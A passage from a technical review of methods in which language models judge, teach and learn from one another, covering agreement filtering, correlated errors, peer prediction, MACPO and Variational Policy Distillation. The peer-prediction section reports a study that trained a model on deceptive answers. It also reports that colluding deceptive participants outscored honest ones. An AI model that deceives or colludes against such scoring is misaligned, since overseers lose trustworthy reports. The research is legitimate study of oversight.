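| 8 | 50.3 | 51.9 |

One example was no better than none, and the gains levelled off after four. This broadly fits CycleAlign's results, in which several demonstrations did better than one and the gains stopped after about five cycles.

He and colleagues also replaced a person's examples with those of other annotators. On the items that allowed this comparison, accuracy fell from 47.7 to 45.0 per cent on harmlessness and from 51.5 to 47.1 per cent on helpfulness, which is no better than with no examples. A person's own examples seem to have helped by giving the model information it could not otherwise get about how that person judges. CycleAlign's updated demonstrations contain much less new information of this kind, since they repeat ChatGPT's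 own rankings.

Adding the annotators' spoken explanations to their choices also raised accuracy, from 48.9 to 50.5 per cent on harmlessness and from 50.1 to 53.7 per cent on helpfulness. The best setting for both tasks used eight examples with explanations, and beat the same model without examples by 9.9 points on harmlessness and 5.8 on helpfulness. Adding records of where people had clicked and how long they had looked at each answer usually made the predictions worse.

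CycleAlign's demonstrations give a ranking without reasons, which might make current judges perform worse. *MedUPS* (2026) reports that five examples showing only the answer lowered accuracy in diagnosing uncommon medical cases, for every open model tested and for both versions of a leading commercial one. This is probably because the models imitated the examples and reasoned less before answering. Diagnosis is a different task from judging, and the ChatGPT of 2023 did not reason at length before replying, so there was less reasoning for such examples to cut short. But a developer who repeated CycleAlign with a reasoning model as the judge would have good grounds to include explanations in the demonstrations.

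An older experiment is closer to CycleAlign's method of showing a judge its own earlier verdicts. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, had GPT-4o rate answers to school mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Without examples in the prompt, two sets of ratings differed on nearly half the answers. The researchers then added GPT-4o's earlier ratings of other answers, each with an explanation. As they increased the number of these examples from one to several hundred, GPT-4o's ratings became more consistent between runs. Adding more questions and answers without ratings had almost no such effect.

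Song, Zheng and colleagues also report that the ratings improved in quality, but GPT-4o judged this too, comparing its new explanations with its old ones and preferring the new. The problems have known solutions, which would have provided an independent check. Without that check, the experiment shows that a judge's own verdicts can make it more consistent, but not that they make it more accurate.

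The same uncertainty applies to CycleAlign. Suppose ChatGPT ranks a pair of answers correctly 70 per cent of the time when asked repeatedly. An example that makes its rankings more consistent could raise that figure towards 100 and give the student cleaner labels. If ChatGPT is right only 30 per cent of the time on another pair, the same effect would make it consistently wrong, and a consistent mistake is easier for the student to learn. The student's own ranking could increase the share of correct labels only if it disagreed with ChatGPT's wrong rankings more often than with its right ones.

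## When agreement between two models is good evidence

CycleAlign adds an example to ChatGPT's prompt only where ChatGPT and the student rank the answers in the same order. Using agreement this way requires no correct labels, but its value depends on how often the two models are both wrong on the same example, which a developer can't work out from their separate accuracies.

### What an agreed label is worth

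Suppose two models each pick the better of two answers. One is right with probability $a$, the other with probability $b$, and their errors are independent. With only two options, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, so the probability that an agreed label is right is

$$\frac{ab}{ab + (1-a)(1-b)}$$

If $a$ is 0.8 and $b$ is 0.7, this is 0.56/0.62, or 0.90. The models agree on 62 per cent of pairs, and a developer who trains only on those pairs gets more accurate labels than either model could supply alone.

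If the accuracies stay the same but the models are both wrong on 15 per cent of pairs instead of 6, they are both right on 65 per cent and agree on 80 per cent. They are then right on 81 per cent of the pairs they agree on, which is hardly better than the stronger judge alone. A developer without correct labels would see only that agreement had risen from 62 to 80 per cent, which looks like an improvement.

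Filtering by agreement can make the labels less accurate. If the weaker judge repeats every mistake of the stronger one, the two disagree only on pairs that the stronger judge got right. Discarding those pairs lowers the accuracy of the remaining labels to 78 per cent.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the overlap. If the models' error rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, then

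$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

An overlap of 15 per cent in the example corresponds to a correlation of 0.49.

Agreement between models is better evidence when a question has many possible answers, because models that are wrong can then give different answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared ways of choosing among 12 solutions that Qwen3-235B wrote to each of 674 olympiad mathematics problems. Taking the most common answer was right 65.4 per cent of the time, compared with 62.2 per cent for having one model score the solutions and 72.6 per cent for choosing the answer that a panel of models from different companies reached most often. The panel's members all gave the same wrong answer on 4 per cent of these problems, but on 14.3 per cent of the questions in a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A preference label has only two possible values,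 so models that get it wrong always agree with each other.

### Co-training and co-teaching

Long before language models, researchers worked out conditions under which two learners can usefully teach each other. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) trained two classifiers to recognise the home pages of university courses, starting from only 12 labelled pages. One classifier used the words on each page, and the other used the words in links pointing to it. Each classifier repeatedly labelled the new pages it was most confident about and added them to the training set. After 30 rounds, the two classifiers combined were wrong on 5.0 per cent of test pages, compared with 11.1 per cent when trained on the 12 labelled pages alone.

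Blum and Mitchell make two assumptions about these "views" of a page. Each view must be enough on its own to classify the page correctly, and among pages of the same class, the words in the links must be unrelated to the words on the page. Under these assumptions, they prove that a classifier only slightly better than chance on one view can supply the labels for training an accurate classifier on the other, provided the second classifier's task can be learned from randomly mislabelled examples.

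In their data, 22 per cent of pages were course pages. Suppose the word "handouts" appears on 10 per cent of all pages, and half of those are course pages. Labelling pages by this word alone misses 77 per cent of course pages and wrongly includes 6 per cent of the others. These labels are poor, but the two error rates add up to less than 100 per cent, so some signal remains, as in Gupta and Joshi's formula for random errors. The mistakes are unrelated to the words in the links, so a classifier that reads the links can average them out over many pages.

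When two language models compare the same pair of answers, they see the same evidence, so a confident tone that misleads one may also mislead the other. A developer could make their judgments more independent by giving them different evidence, for example by showing one the code and the other the results of running it.

*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for labelled data in which many labels are wrong, and it does not use separate views. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise mislabelled examples, so an example with a small loss early in training probably has a correct label. The method uses this tendency to train two networks that differ only in their random starting weights. For each batch, each network selects the examples on which its own loss is smallest, and the other network trains on them.

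In a test on small photographs in ten classes, 45 per cent of the labels in each class were changed to one particular wrong class. Co-teaching reached 72.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 58.1 per cent for a single network that selected its own examples and 49.5 per cent for ordinary training. When 20 per cent of the labels were instead changed at random, co-teaching was less than two points ahead of the single network. Exchanging examples thus helped most when the errors were numerous and followed a pattern.

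The exchange helps only while the networks differ. *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2019) reports that the two networks gradually converge, after which co-teaching amounts to one network selecting its own examples. The paper's solution is to consider only the examples on which the networks disagree and select those with small losses. This is nearly the opposite of CycleAlign's rule. It works because every example also has a label from outside the two networks, which is right often enough to help settle the disagreement. When a student disagrees with its judge, there is usually no outside label to help settle it.

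### How training removes independence

A student that learns from a judge's labels also learns some of the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge is right 80 per cent of the time and the student begins at 70 per cent with independent errors. As training proceeds, the student reproduces the judge's verdict on a growing share of pairs and relies on its original judgement for the rest:

| Share of verdicts copied | Student's accuracy | Agreement with judge | Agreed labels that are right |
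|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 62% | 90% |
| 50% | 75% | 81% | 84% |
| 90% | 79% | 96% | 81% |
| 100% | 80% | 100% | 80% |

The student improves throughout and agrees with the judge more often, but this agreement becomes less useful as a check on the judge, and by the end it is useless for that purpose. The student's ranking in CycleAlign loses its independence in the same way.

Real students do not copy this evenly, and in Burns and colleagues' experiments the larger ones copied fewer errors. A developer can also compare the judge's labels with those of a model that has not trained on them, such as a frozen copy of the original student. One of the Claude agents' methods similarly gave more weight to labels that matched a probe fitted almost entirely without them. But a frozen student does not improve, and it may already share some of the judge's errors.

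### How often models make the same mistakes

Language models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models also tended to share errors when they came from different companies.

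*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure, 87 per cent, on legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. These studies show that models often choose the same wrong answers. They don't directly measure how often two judges would both be wrong about a preference pair, where two wrong verdicts are always identical.

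Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. The basic form of their measure is

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

where the expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would have. For the judges who agreed on 80 per cent of pairs instead of 62, $\kappa$ is 0.18/0.38, or 0.47. The full version, called CAPA, also takes account of the probability each model gives to each option. Across 130 models, those with higher accuracy were more similar to their peers from other developers.

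Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67 per cent of those from Llama 3.1 70B. But the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51 to 41 per cent. On average, a judge's marks had a correlation of 0.84 with its similarity to the model it was marking. Adjusting for the marked model's accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

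Strong students also gained less from weak supervisors that were more similar to them. Over 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the gap in accuracy. Some of the improvement came from knowledge that the supervisor had and the student lacked. The student trained on the supervisor's labels correctly answered 42.2 per cent of the questions that the supervisor got right but a student trained on correct labels got wrong. A label the student disagrees with can therefore be more useful to it than one it agrees with, if the supervisor is right. These results are correlational, and the researchers had no way to make a model less similar without also changing its abilities.

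The best evidence on preference labels comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which Gupta and Joshi cite. On 1,000 pairs of answers from a public preference benchmark, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.44. In the example with accuracies of 80 and 70 per cent, a correlation this high would make both judges wrong on 14 per cent of pairs, so the assumed 15 per cent is realistic. In a separate test, where the judges assessed the relationship between two sentences, having them reason in writing raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

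Models can also agree closely with one another and still differ from people. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' difficulties in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they agreed with one another at 0.76 to 0.78 but with the human consensus at 0.52 to 0.60.

Choosing judges from different families seems to help less than developers might hope. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairs from different families had an error correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family. In the running example, that difference would raise the accuracy of agreed labels from 83 to 85 per cent. In the study, both models accepted 9.8 per cent of false claims in same-family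 pairs and 8.9 per cent in different-family pairs, but with another type of classifier the share was slightly higher for different-family pairs. *SynthAVE* (2026) found a larger difference among judges of product data, with a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them.

Gorbett and colleagues also show how to detect some shared errors without correct labels. They present a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models accept both claims, they share an error whichever claim is true. On three of the datasets, this check caught between 30 and 78 per cent of the shared errors in the models' written verdicts, after adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes. A developer can check preference labels in much the same way by reversing the order of the answers. If two judges pick whichever answer comes first both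 times, they share an error. But if both judges consistently prefer the wrong answer, this check misses the error.

### Agreement on easy cases

Even without a shared bias, models tend to agree on easy cases and disagree on hard ones. Suppose half the pairs are easy and half hard, and the two judges' errors are independent within each half. The stronger judge is right on 95 per cent of the easy pairs and 65 per cent of the hard ones, and the weaker judge is right on 90 per cent of the easy pairs and 50 per cent of the hard ones. Their overall accuracies are again 80 and 70 per cent.

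They agree on 68 per cent of all pairs and are right on 87 per cent of those. Agreement helps less than this accuracy suggests, because nearly two thirds of the agreed pairs are easy ones that the stronger judge needed little help with. On the hard pairs, where the weaker judge is only guessing, an agreed label is right 65 per cent of the time, which is exactly the stronger judge's own accuracy on them. More than three quarters of the pairs that the developer discards for disagreement are hard, so the student gets less training where it probably has the most to learn.

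Kohli's test on pairs of sentences shows the same pattern. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9 per cent of them. On the rest, the majority was right 63.1 per cent of the time. Agreement was a good guide to which items were easy, but the judges were unanimously wrong on 29 items, which would almost never happen with nine independent judges of the same accuracies.

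On very hard questions, unanimity can be a sign that the answer is wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined sets of eight candidate answers to medical questions. On a benchmark at the limits of expert knowledge, all eight agreed on 29 per cent of the questions, and 79 per cent of those unanimous answers were wrong. Across three benchmarks, retrieving evidence against each unanimous answer and asking again overturned only 14.0 to 26.5 per cent of the wrong answers, along with 3.3 to 5.5 per cent of the right ones. On one of these benchmarks, just telling the model to argue the other side overturned none.

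### Peer prediction

If a developer rewards models for agreeing, they can earn the reward by all giving the same stock answer. Peer prediction, a method that economists developed for surveys and reviews whose answers nobody can check, rewards a report for how well it helps predict other people's reports. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. A model called the expert estimates how likely one participant's answer $A_t$ is, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer $A_s$. The second participant earns

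$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t)$$

If the two independent judges are 80 and 70 per cent accurate and either option is equally likely to be correct, the expert gives each possible answer from the weaker judge a probability of 0.5 before reading the stronger judge's answer. Afterwards it gives the matching answer 0.62. If the expert takes the stronger judge's reports at face value, that judge scores 0.029 on average by reporting honestly, −0.030 by always naming the same option, and −0.088 by always reversing its answer.

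The guarantee of honesty requires that the participants and the expert share the same beliefs about how the answers are related, and that the expert report its probabilities honestly. Under these conditions, no participant gains by lying alone, and no other stable arrangement gives participants higher scores than honesty. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is still approximately the best policy when beliefs differ, if there are many participants and experts drawn from the same varied population. Neither result covers participants that coordinate their lies. Honest answers can also be wrong, since models that share a misconception predict one another well and get high scores for reporting it.

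In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then ran DPO on 120,000 pairs of answers, each with one high and one low peer-prediction score. Although the expert had only 135 million parameters, this training restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using a seven-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge. It had little effect on a Llama model that had not learned to deceive. The experiment therefore shows that the method can repair dishonesty, but not that it can make an honest model more accurate. They kept the expert fixed, although the method includes a score that could be used to train it.

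Surprisingly, the method worked best with small experts. Qiu and colleagues argue that a weak expert has to rely on the participant's report because it can't predict the answers unaided, as a capable expert can, so a misleading report harms its predictions more. In another test, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert, and 0.24 with an ordinary 7-billion-parameter judge. A developer who already has a capable judge may therefore get better results by asking it directly.

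Collusion was also a problem. With a seven-billion-parameter expert and four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least two participants were deceptive. A much smaller expert was less vulnerable to this, but its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across areas of mathematics, close to zero in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy.

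## Teachers that learn from their students

A student that learned from a judge is a poor check on that judge's opinions, but its mistakes still show which exercises it can't do yet and which explanations help it. Some methods use this information to change what a teacher writes, and others also retrain the teacher.

### Exercises aimed at the student's weaknesses

Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Lion*, had ChatGPT write new exercises of the kinds its student was doing badly. The students were LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the first exercises were the 52,000 instructions from Alpaca's training data. Each round had three steps:

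1. ChatGPT answers the instructions, and the student trains on those answers by SFT.
2. ChatGPT scores its own answer and the student's answer to every instruction collected so far, in both orders. An instruction counts as hard if ChatGPT's answer leads by at least one point.
3. ChatGPT writes 6,000 new instructions for the next round. Half resemble hard ones. The other half cover the same subjects as easy ones but ask for something less common.

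After three rounds, the training data came to about 70,000 instructions. ChatGPT's weights stayed the same throughout, so the student influenced only the exercises.

On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the larger student averaged 36.2 per cent, compared with 23.3 for Vicuna, an open chatbot of the same size, and 48.9 for ChatGPT. But the scoring counted the first capital letter in an answer as the model's choice. On one task with seven options, Vicuna got 1.2 per cent, where guessing would give about 14, so part of its deficit was probably due to the format of its answers.

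A more useful comparison varies the threshold for counting an instruction as hard. At a threshold of zero, every instruction counts as hard unless the student outscores ChatGPT, so the student's results hardly affect the new exercises. The smaller student averaged 26.5 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard at this threshold and 32.0 at the usual threshold of one point. It scored 30.8 when all the new exercises resembled hard instructions and 24.3 when none did. Targeting the student's weaknesses therefore seems to have helped, although the researchers apparently chose these settings using the same tests they reported.

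### Retraining the teacher on what helps

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Teacher with Student Preferences for Tailored Training Data Generation*, also changed the teacher's weights. In their method, ARTE, Llama 3 70B wrote practice questions with explained answers for a Gemma student with two billion parameters. For each of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, it wrote 250 questions and four explanations of each. The researchers put each question $q$ and explanation $r$ into the student's prompt as an in-context demonstration and measured how well the student then answered 40 other questions:

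$$s(q,r) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(q',a')\in D}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{student}(q' \mid q,r) = a'\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of 40 questions $q'$ with their correct answers $a'$, and the bracket is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the student gets 18 questions right after reading one explanation and 12 after reading another, the explanations score 0.45 and 0.30.

The researchers used DPO to train the teacher to prefer the highest-scoring explanation of each question over the lowest-scoring one. They did the same with whole questions, using the average score of each question's explanations. The retrained teacher wrote a new set of examples, and the student trained on them by SFT. These are the student's scores on BIG-Bench Hard, in per cent:

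| Source of the training examples | No examples in the test prompt | Three examples in the test prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.09 | 35.57 |
| Best existing public dataset | 7.42 | 37.29 |
| Original teacher | 37.55 | 40.04 |
| Retrained teacher, explanations only | 37.94 | 41.30 |
| Retrained teacher, questions only | 41.73 | 42.78 |
| Retrained teacher, both | 41.96 | 43.44 |

The large gain in the first column comes from practising the tasks in the test, and probably from learning how to present an answer, since three examples in the prompt improve the untrained model almost as much. Retraining the teacher added 4.41 points in the first column and 3.40 in the second, mostly through better questions. These gains may understate the student's influence, because the original teacher's dataset already used, for each question, the explanation that had helped the student most.

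The retrained teacher's examples also raised the scores of two other models of about the same size by 2.1 to 3.1 points, but did not help the larger Gemma 7B. This fits the researchers' view that the teacher had learned what suits small models, though Gemma 7B may have had less to gain. The student influenced the teacher only once, before the student's own training began, and that influence depended on 920 questions with known answers.

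### MACPO's loop

In both of these methods, the teacher is much more capable than the student. *MACPO* (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tested a two-way method with teachers smaller than the student, and repeated the exchange for several rounds. The student was Llama 2 70B, and the three teachers were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. All four were pretrained models that had not yet learned to follow instructions.

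For each dataset, the researchers took 10,000 conversations that people had judged and split them in half. They trained the teachers by SFT on the good answers in the first half. One teacher then answered the questions in the second half, and the student trained on those answers. So far, this is plain weak supervision, as in Burns and colleagues' experiments.

The researchers also made a bad-answer copy of each model. The teachers' copies trained on bad answers from the first half of the data, and the student's copy trained on answers that one of those copies wrote. The bad-answer copies supply the rejected answers for DPO and do not change again. Each round then has five steps:

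1. All three teachers answer the questions in the second half of the data.
2. For each question, the student keeps the answer it finds least surprising. This is the chosen answer.
3. The student's bad-answer copy writes the rejected answer.
4. The student trains on these pairs.
5. The updated student answers the same questions, and each teacher trains to prefer the student's answers to those of its own bad-answer copy.

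The chosen answer always comes from a different kind of model, because a model that keeps training on its own good answers may collapse. The rejected answer comes from a copy of the model itself, because Lyu and colleagues expect a model to benefit most from unlearning mistakes it is likely to make.

The loss for each model is DPO's, with an added SFT term for the chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

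The weight $\gamma$ is 0.2. DPO alone can lower the probability of both answers, as long as it lowers the rejected answer's probability more. The SFT term counteracts this.

The measure of surprise is perplexity. Its standard formula is

$$\text{PPL}(y\mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{m=1}^{|y|}\log P_S(y_m\mid x,\,y_{<m})\Big)$$

where $P_S$ is the probability that the student gives to each token of the answer. If every token has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. The formula printed in the paper adds the token probabilities where it should multiply them, which would give a value below 1 for an answer of ordinary length. The paper reports perplexities of about 10 to 12, so the researchers evidently used the standard formula.

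Perplexity measures how typical an answer is for the student, not how good it is, but it was still a useful filter. When the researchers chose among the teachers' answers at random, the student's average reward after three rounds was 64.50, compared with 67.85 when they used perplexity.

### MACPO's results

An open reward model scored the answers from 0 to 100 on three test sets: the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF, and PKU-SafeRLHF. These are the averages for the 70-billion-parameter student:

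| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weak supervision | 49.41 | | |
| The same with a confidence term | 49.07 | | |
| SPIN | 51.62 | 46.02 | |
| RLAIF | 53.61 | 53.25 | 53.34 |
| RLCD | 55.26 | 55.22 | 55.28 |
| Self-rewarding | 54.96 | 56.57 | 55.62 |
| MACPO | 59.47 | 67.35 | 67.85 |

RLCD makes its preference pairs by giving the untrained 70-billion-parameter model two prompts, one that encourages good behaviour and one that encourages bad. In the RLAIF run, the judge was the Llama 2 7B teacher.

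MACPO's lead was much larger on HH-RLHF than on PKU-SafeRLHF, where it finished at 63.49 and self-rewarding at 60.38. Human raters also compared answers to 100 prompts from each test set. The table shows how often MACPO won, tied and lost:

| MACPO against | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCD | 74 / 14 / 12 | 50 / 27 / 23 | 80 / 15 / 5 |
| Self-rewarding | 80 / 9 / 11 | 66 / 15 / 19 | 56 / 28 / 16 |
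| Weak supervision with a confidence term | 91 / 6 / 3 | 69 / 17 / 14 | 90 / 9 / 1 |

People preferred MACPO in all nine comparisons, often by a wider margin than the reward scores would predict. The scores are on a logistic scale, so on PKU-SafeRLHF a rater with the reward model's preferences would choose an average MACPO answer over an average self-rewarding one about 53 per cent of the time. In that comparison, people chose MACPO's answers more than three times as often as the self-rewarding ones.

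Length may explain some of this preference. The MACPO student answers a question about whether Bali is worth visiting with a long paragraph on beaches, temples, activities and local dishes, while most of the other models write one to three sentences. The extra detail is useful, but none of the comparisons corrects for length. Lyu and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the models, and its instructions for rating helpfulness mention the level of detail.

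MACPO's lead nearly disappears on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten. GPT-4 gave the MACPO student 4.63 and the RLCD student 4.59. RLCD uses no teachers, so learning from three brought little benefit on general questions.

### What the mutual learning added

In the first round, the student trains before any teacher has learned from it, so retrained teachers did not contribute to its score of 59.47. That score is already higher than any other method's best. Measured from plain weak supervision, the first round accounts for 10.06 of the 18.44 points gained, so mutual learning can account for at most the other 8.38.

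Further runs suggest that it did contribute. When the researchers froze the teachers after their initial training, the student ended with lower rewards. When the student learned from its own good answers instead of the teachers', its rewards began to fall in the second round. With a single teacher that kept learning, the student's rewards fell after the second round on all three test sets.

Lyu and colleagues attribute the advantage of three teachers to more varied good answers. Filtering may also contribute, since the student can filter answers only when it has several to choose from. With three teachers and no filter, the average fell from 64.63 in the second round to 64.50 in the third. The full method gained only half a point in its last round, so a fourth might have brought a decline.

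The frozen-teacher run is the most direct test of the two-way part of the method, and it favours retraining the teachers. But it doesn't show that they needed to learn from the student, because retraining also taught them to avoid bad answers, which their initial SFT had not done. The researchers could instead have run DPO on the human comparisons they already had for the first half of the data. If teachers trained that way had helped the student just as much, the student's answers would have been unnecessary for retraining them.

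The bad answers raise a second problem of attribution. The bad-answer copies first trained on answers that people had rejected, which none of the competing methods used, so MACPO had more human information about what to avoid. The RLAIF judge, for example, had learned only to write good answers, not to compare them. Tao and Li's much smaller judge had trained on both sides of human comparisons, and its labels worked about as well as human ones. RLAIF with that kind of judge would have been a fairer baseline.

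It is also unclear how weak the teachers were. Llama 3 8B belongs to a newer generation than Llama 2 70B, and a model with fewer parameters can be better at a given task. On a sample of 100 helpfulness questions, the models scored as follows:

| Model | Reward | Perplexity for the student |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (the student) | 37.96 | 9.80 |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.94 | 11.87 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.63 | 11.95 |
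| Llama 2 7B | 42.31 | 12.00 |

The student's score is close to the 38.30 that plain weak supervision reached on the full helpfulness test, so these appear to be the models before the first round. At that point, all three teachers were better at the task than the student, including the one from the student's own family, which has a tenth as many parameters as the student. Their lead reflects training as well as ability, because the teachers had learned from human answers, while the student had learned from a teacher's answers.

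Training the student on human answers to the second half of the questions would have shown how well it could do with good supervision. The performance gap recovered cannot be calculated without that ceiling. MACPO shows that small teachers and a large student can improve together, but whether the student was using abilities that its teachers lacked is still an open question.

### Training a teacher to use feedback

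A teacher can also learn from the student when both are the same model. In self-distillation, for example, the two share a model, but only the teacher sees helpful context such as an error message. The teacher's weights change along with the student's, but the usual method doesn't train the teacher to use that context better.

In *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026) argue that such a teacher eventually stops helping. Once the student has learned the obvious corrections, reading the feedback changes the model's predictions less and less. Their method, Variational Policy Distillation (VPD), therefore alternates between training the teacher and training the student.

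Let $C$ be the feedback on an attempt, $q$ the model when it sees the feedback, and $\pi_\theta$ the model when it does not. The teacher's objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(\cdot\mid x,C)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where the reward $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the usual KL-penalised objective, except that the anchor is the current student instead of a frozen copy of the original model.

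To avoid generating new answers with the teacher, the researchers train it on attempts that the student has already made. Each attempt gets a score for how much more probable it is with the feedback than without it:

$$\tilde r(x,y,C) = \beta\log\frac{q(y\mid x,C)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

They cannot use ordinary DPO, because each attempt has its own feedback and no two attempts share the same prompt. The loss instead treats correct attempts $y^{+}$ and failed ones $y^{-}$ separately:

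$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y^{+}}\big[\log\sigma(\tilde r^{+}-\delta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y^{-}}\big[\log\sigma(\delta-\tilde r^{-})\big]$$

Here $\tilde r^{+}$ and $\tilde r^{-}$ are the scores of correct and failed attempts, and $\delta$ is the midpoint between their averages. If correct attempts average 0.5 and failed ones 0.1, $\delta$ is 0.3, and training pushes the scores of correct attempts further above $\delta$ and those of failed attempts further below it. The teacher thus learns to interpret feedback in a way that separates correct attempts from failed ones.

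In the other half of the cycle, the teacher's predictions stay fixed, and the student trains to match them at every token of its own attempts, as in on-policy distillation.

In the main experiments, the teacher is updated once for every five student updates. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) derives a related method from the same mathematics, but there the teacher learns from its own answers.

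A moving anchor lets a student go much further than a fixed one. In the earlier illustration with 100 ranked answers, the best student under a fixed anchor moved from rank 40 to 46.25 and no further. If each cycle starts from the latest student and the rewards are accurate, the student reaches rank 52.5 in the second cycle and passes 80 in the seventh.

The drawback is that nothing limits the total distance from the original model. Even ideal cycles can lower the usual objective, which includes a penalty for leaving that model, although Li, Nijkamp and colleagues offer a proof that they never do. Starting from the original model, one such cycle already reaches the best student under that objective, so the next will normally overshoot it. The average reward keeps rising, which matters more when a program or an answer key supplies reliable rewards. *β-OPSD*, a later method, also tries to make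 self-distillation less brittle, in its case by making the strength of the KL penalty adjustable.

### Results of Variational Policy Distillation

For programming problems, the feedback was the error message or failed test from running the student's code, and separate hidden tests determined the final score. For science questions, the feedback was another attempt by the student at the same question that had reached the right answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. GRPO is a common reinforcement-learning method that uses only the final reward. The "combined" column shows the best of three methods that merge this reward with self-distillation in a single update.

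| Student and task | GRPO | Self-distillation | Combined | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, programming | 45.61 | 47.33 | 47.52 | 49.62 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, science | 69.81 | 66.34 | 67.24 | 74.34 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 73.11 | 74.44 | 73.50 | 77.15 |
| OLMo 3 7B, science | 65.71 | 66.07 | 69.14 | 70.80 |

VPD leads in every row. The comparison with ordinary self-distillation is not quite fair, because VPD also trains directly on which attempts were correct. But the combined methods have that information too, and VPD beats the best of them by 1.66 to 7.10 points, so its advantage seems to come partly from how it uses the rewards.

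How often the teacher is updated also matters. With Qwen3-1.7B on science questions, updating the teacher after every student update gave 70.21 per cent, and updating it after every ten gave 69.27. Both are better than the 66.34 from a teacher with no training of its own, but close to the 69.81 from GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The clear advantage over GRPO in this test therefore depends on the chosen interval of five student updates.

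The researchers also tracked the gap between the teacher's scores for correct and failed attempts at the programming problems. The gap shrank under ordinary self-distillation and grew under VPD. This supports their explanation, although we would expect some growth because the teacher's loss directly rewards a larger gap.

It is harder to tell whether the student improves because it has a better teacher. Teacher and student share all their weights, so an update that makes correct answers more probable with feedback may also make them more probable without it. The teacher's training could then help the student directly, before any distillation. A run with only the teacher's updates would show how much of the gain comes from this direct effect. Separate weights would also answer the question, but they would take more memory. Even with shared weights, VPD takes 30 to 55 per cent longer to run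 than ordinary self-distillation.

VPD also worked when the model criticised its own failed attempts. Qwen3-8B then reached 78.14 per cent on science questions, compared with 74.87 per cent for self-distillation with the same kind of critique. The model saw the letter of the correct option when it wrote each critique, so it already knew the attempt was wrong and only had to explain why.

On mathematics, plain reinforcement learning with GRPO did better, bringing Qwen3-8B to 83.8 per cent on the MATH-500 test. Ordinary self-distillation collapsed during training, and VPD only delayed the collapse. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues suspect that slightly wrong guidance does more harm in a strict derivation, and that the student learns better there by exploring freely and learning only from complete, correct solutions.

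VPD also did worse than GRPO when the student was a pretrained model that had not been trained to follow instructions. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 63.95 per cent on science questions with VPD and 74.49 with GRPO. With ordinary self-distillation, its score fell to zero within a few steps, probably because a model that can't yet follow instructions can make little use of the feedback in its prompt. Training the teacher slowed this decline but did not prevent it, because the teacher had the same limited ability as the student.

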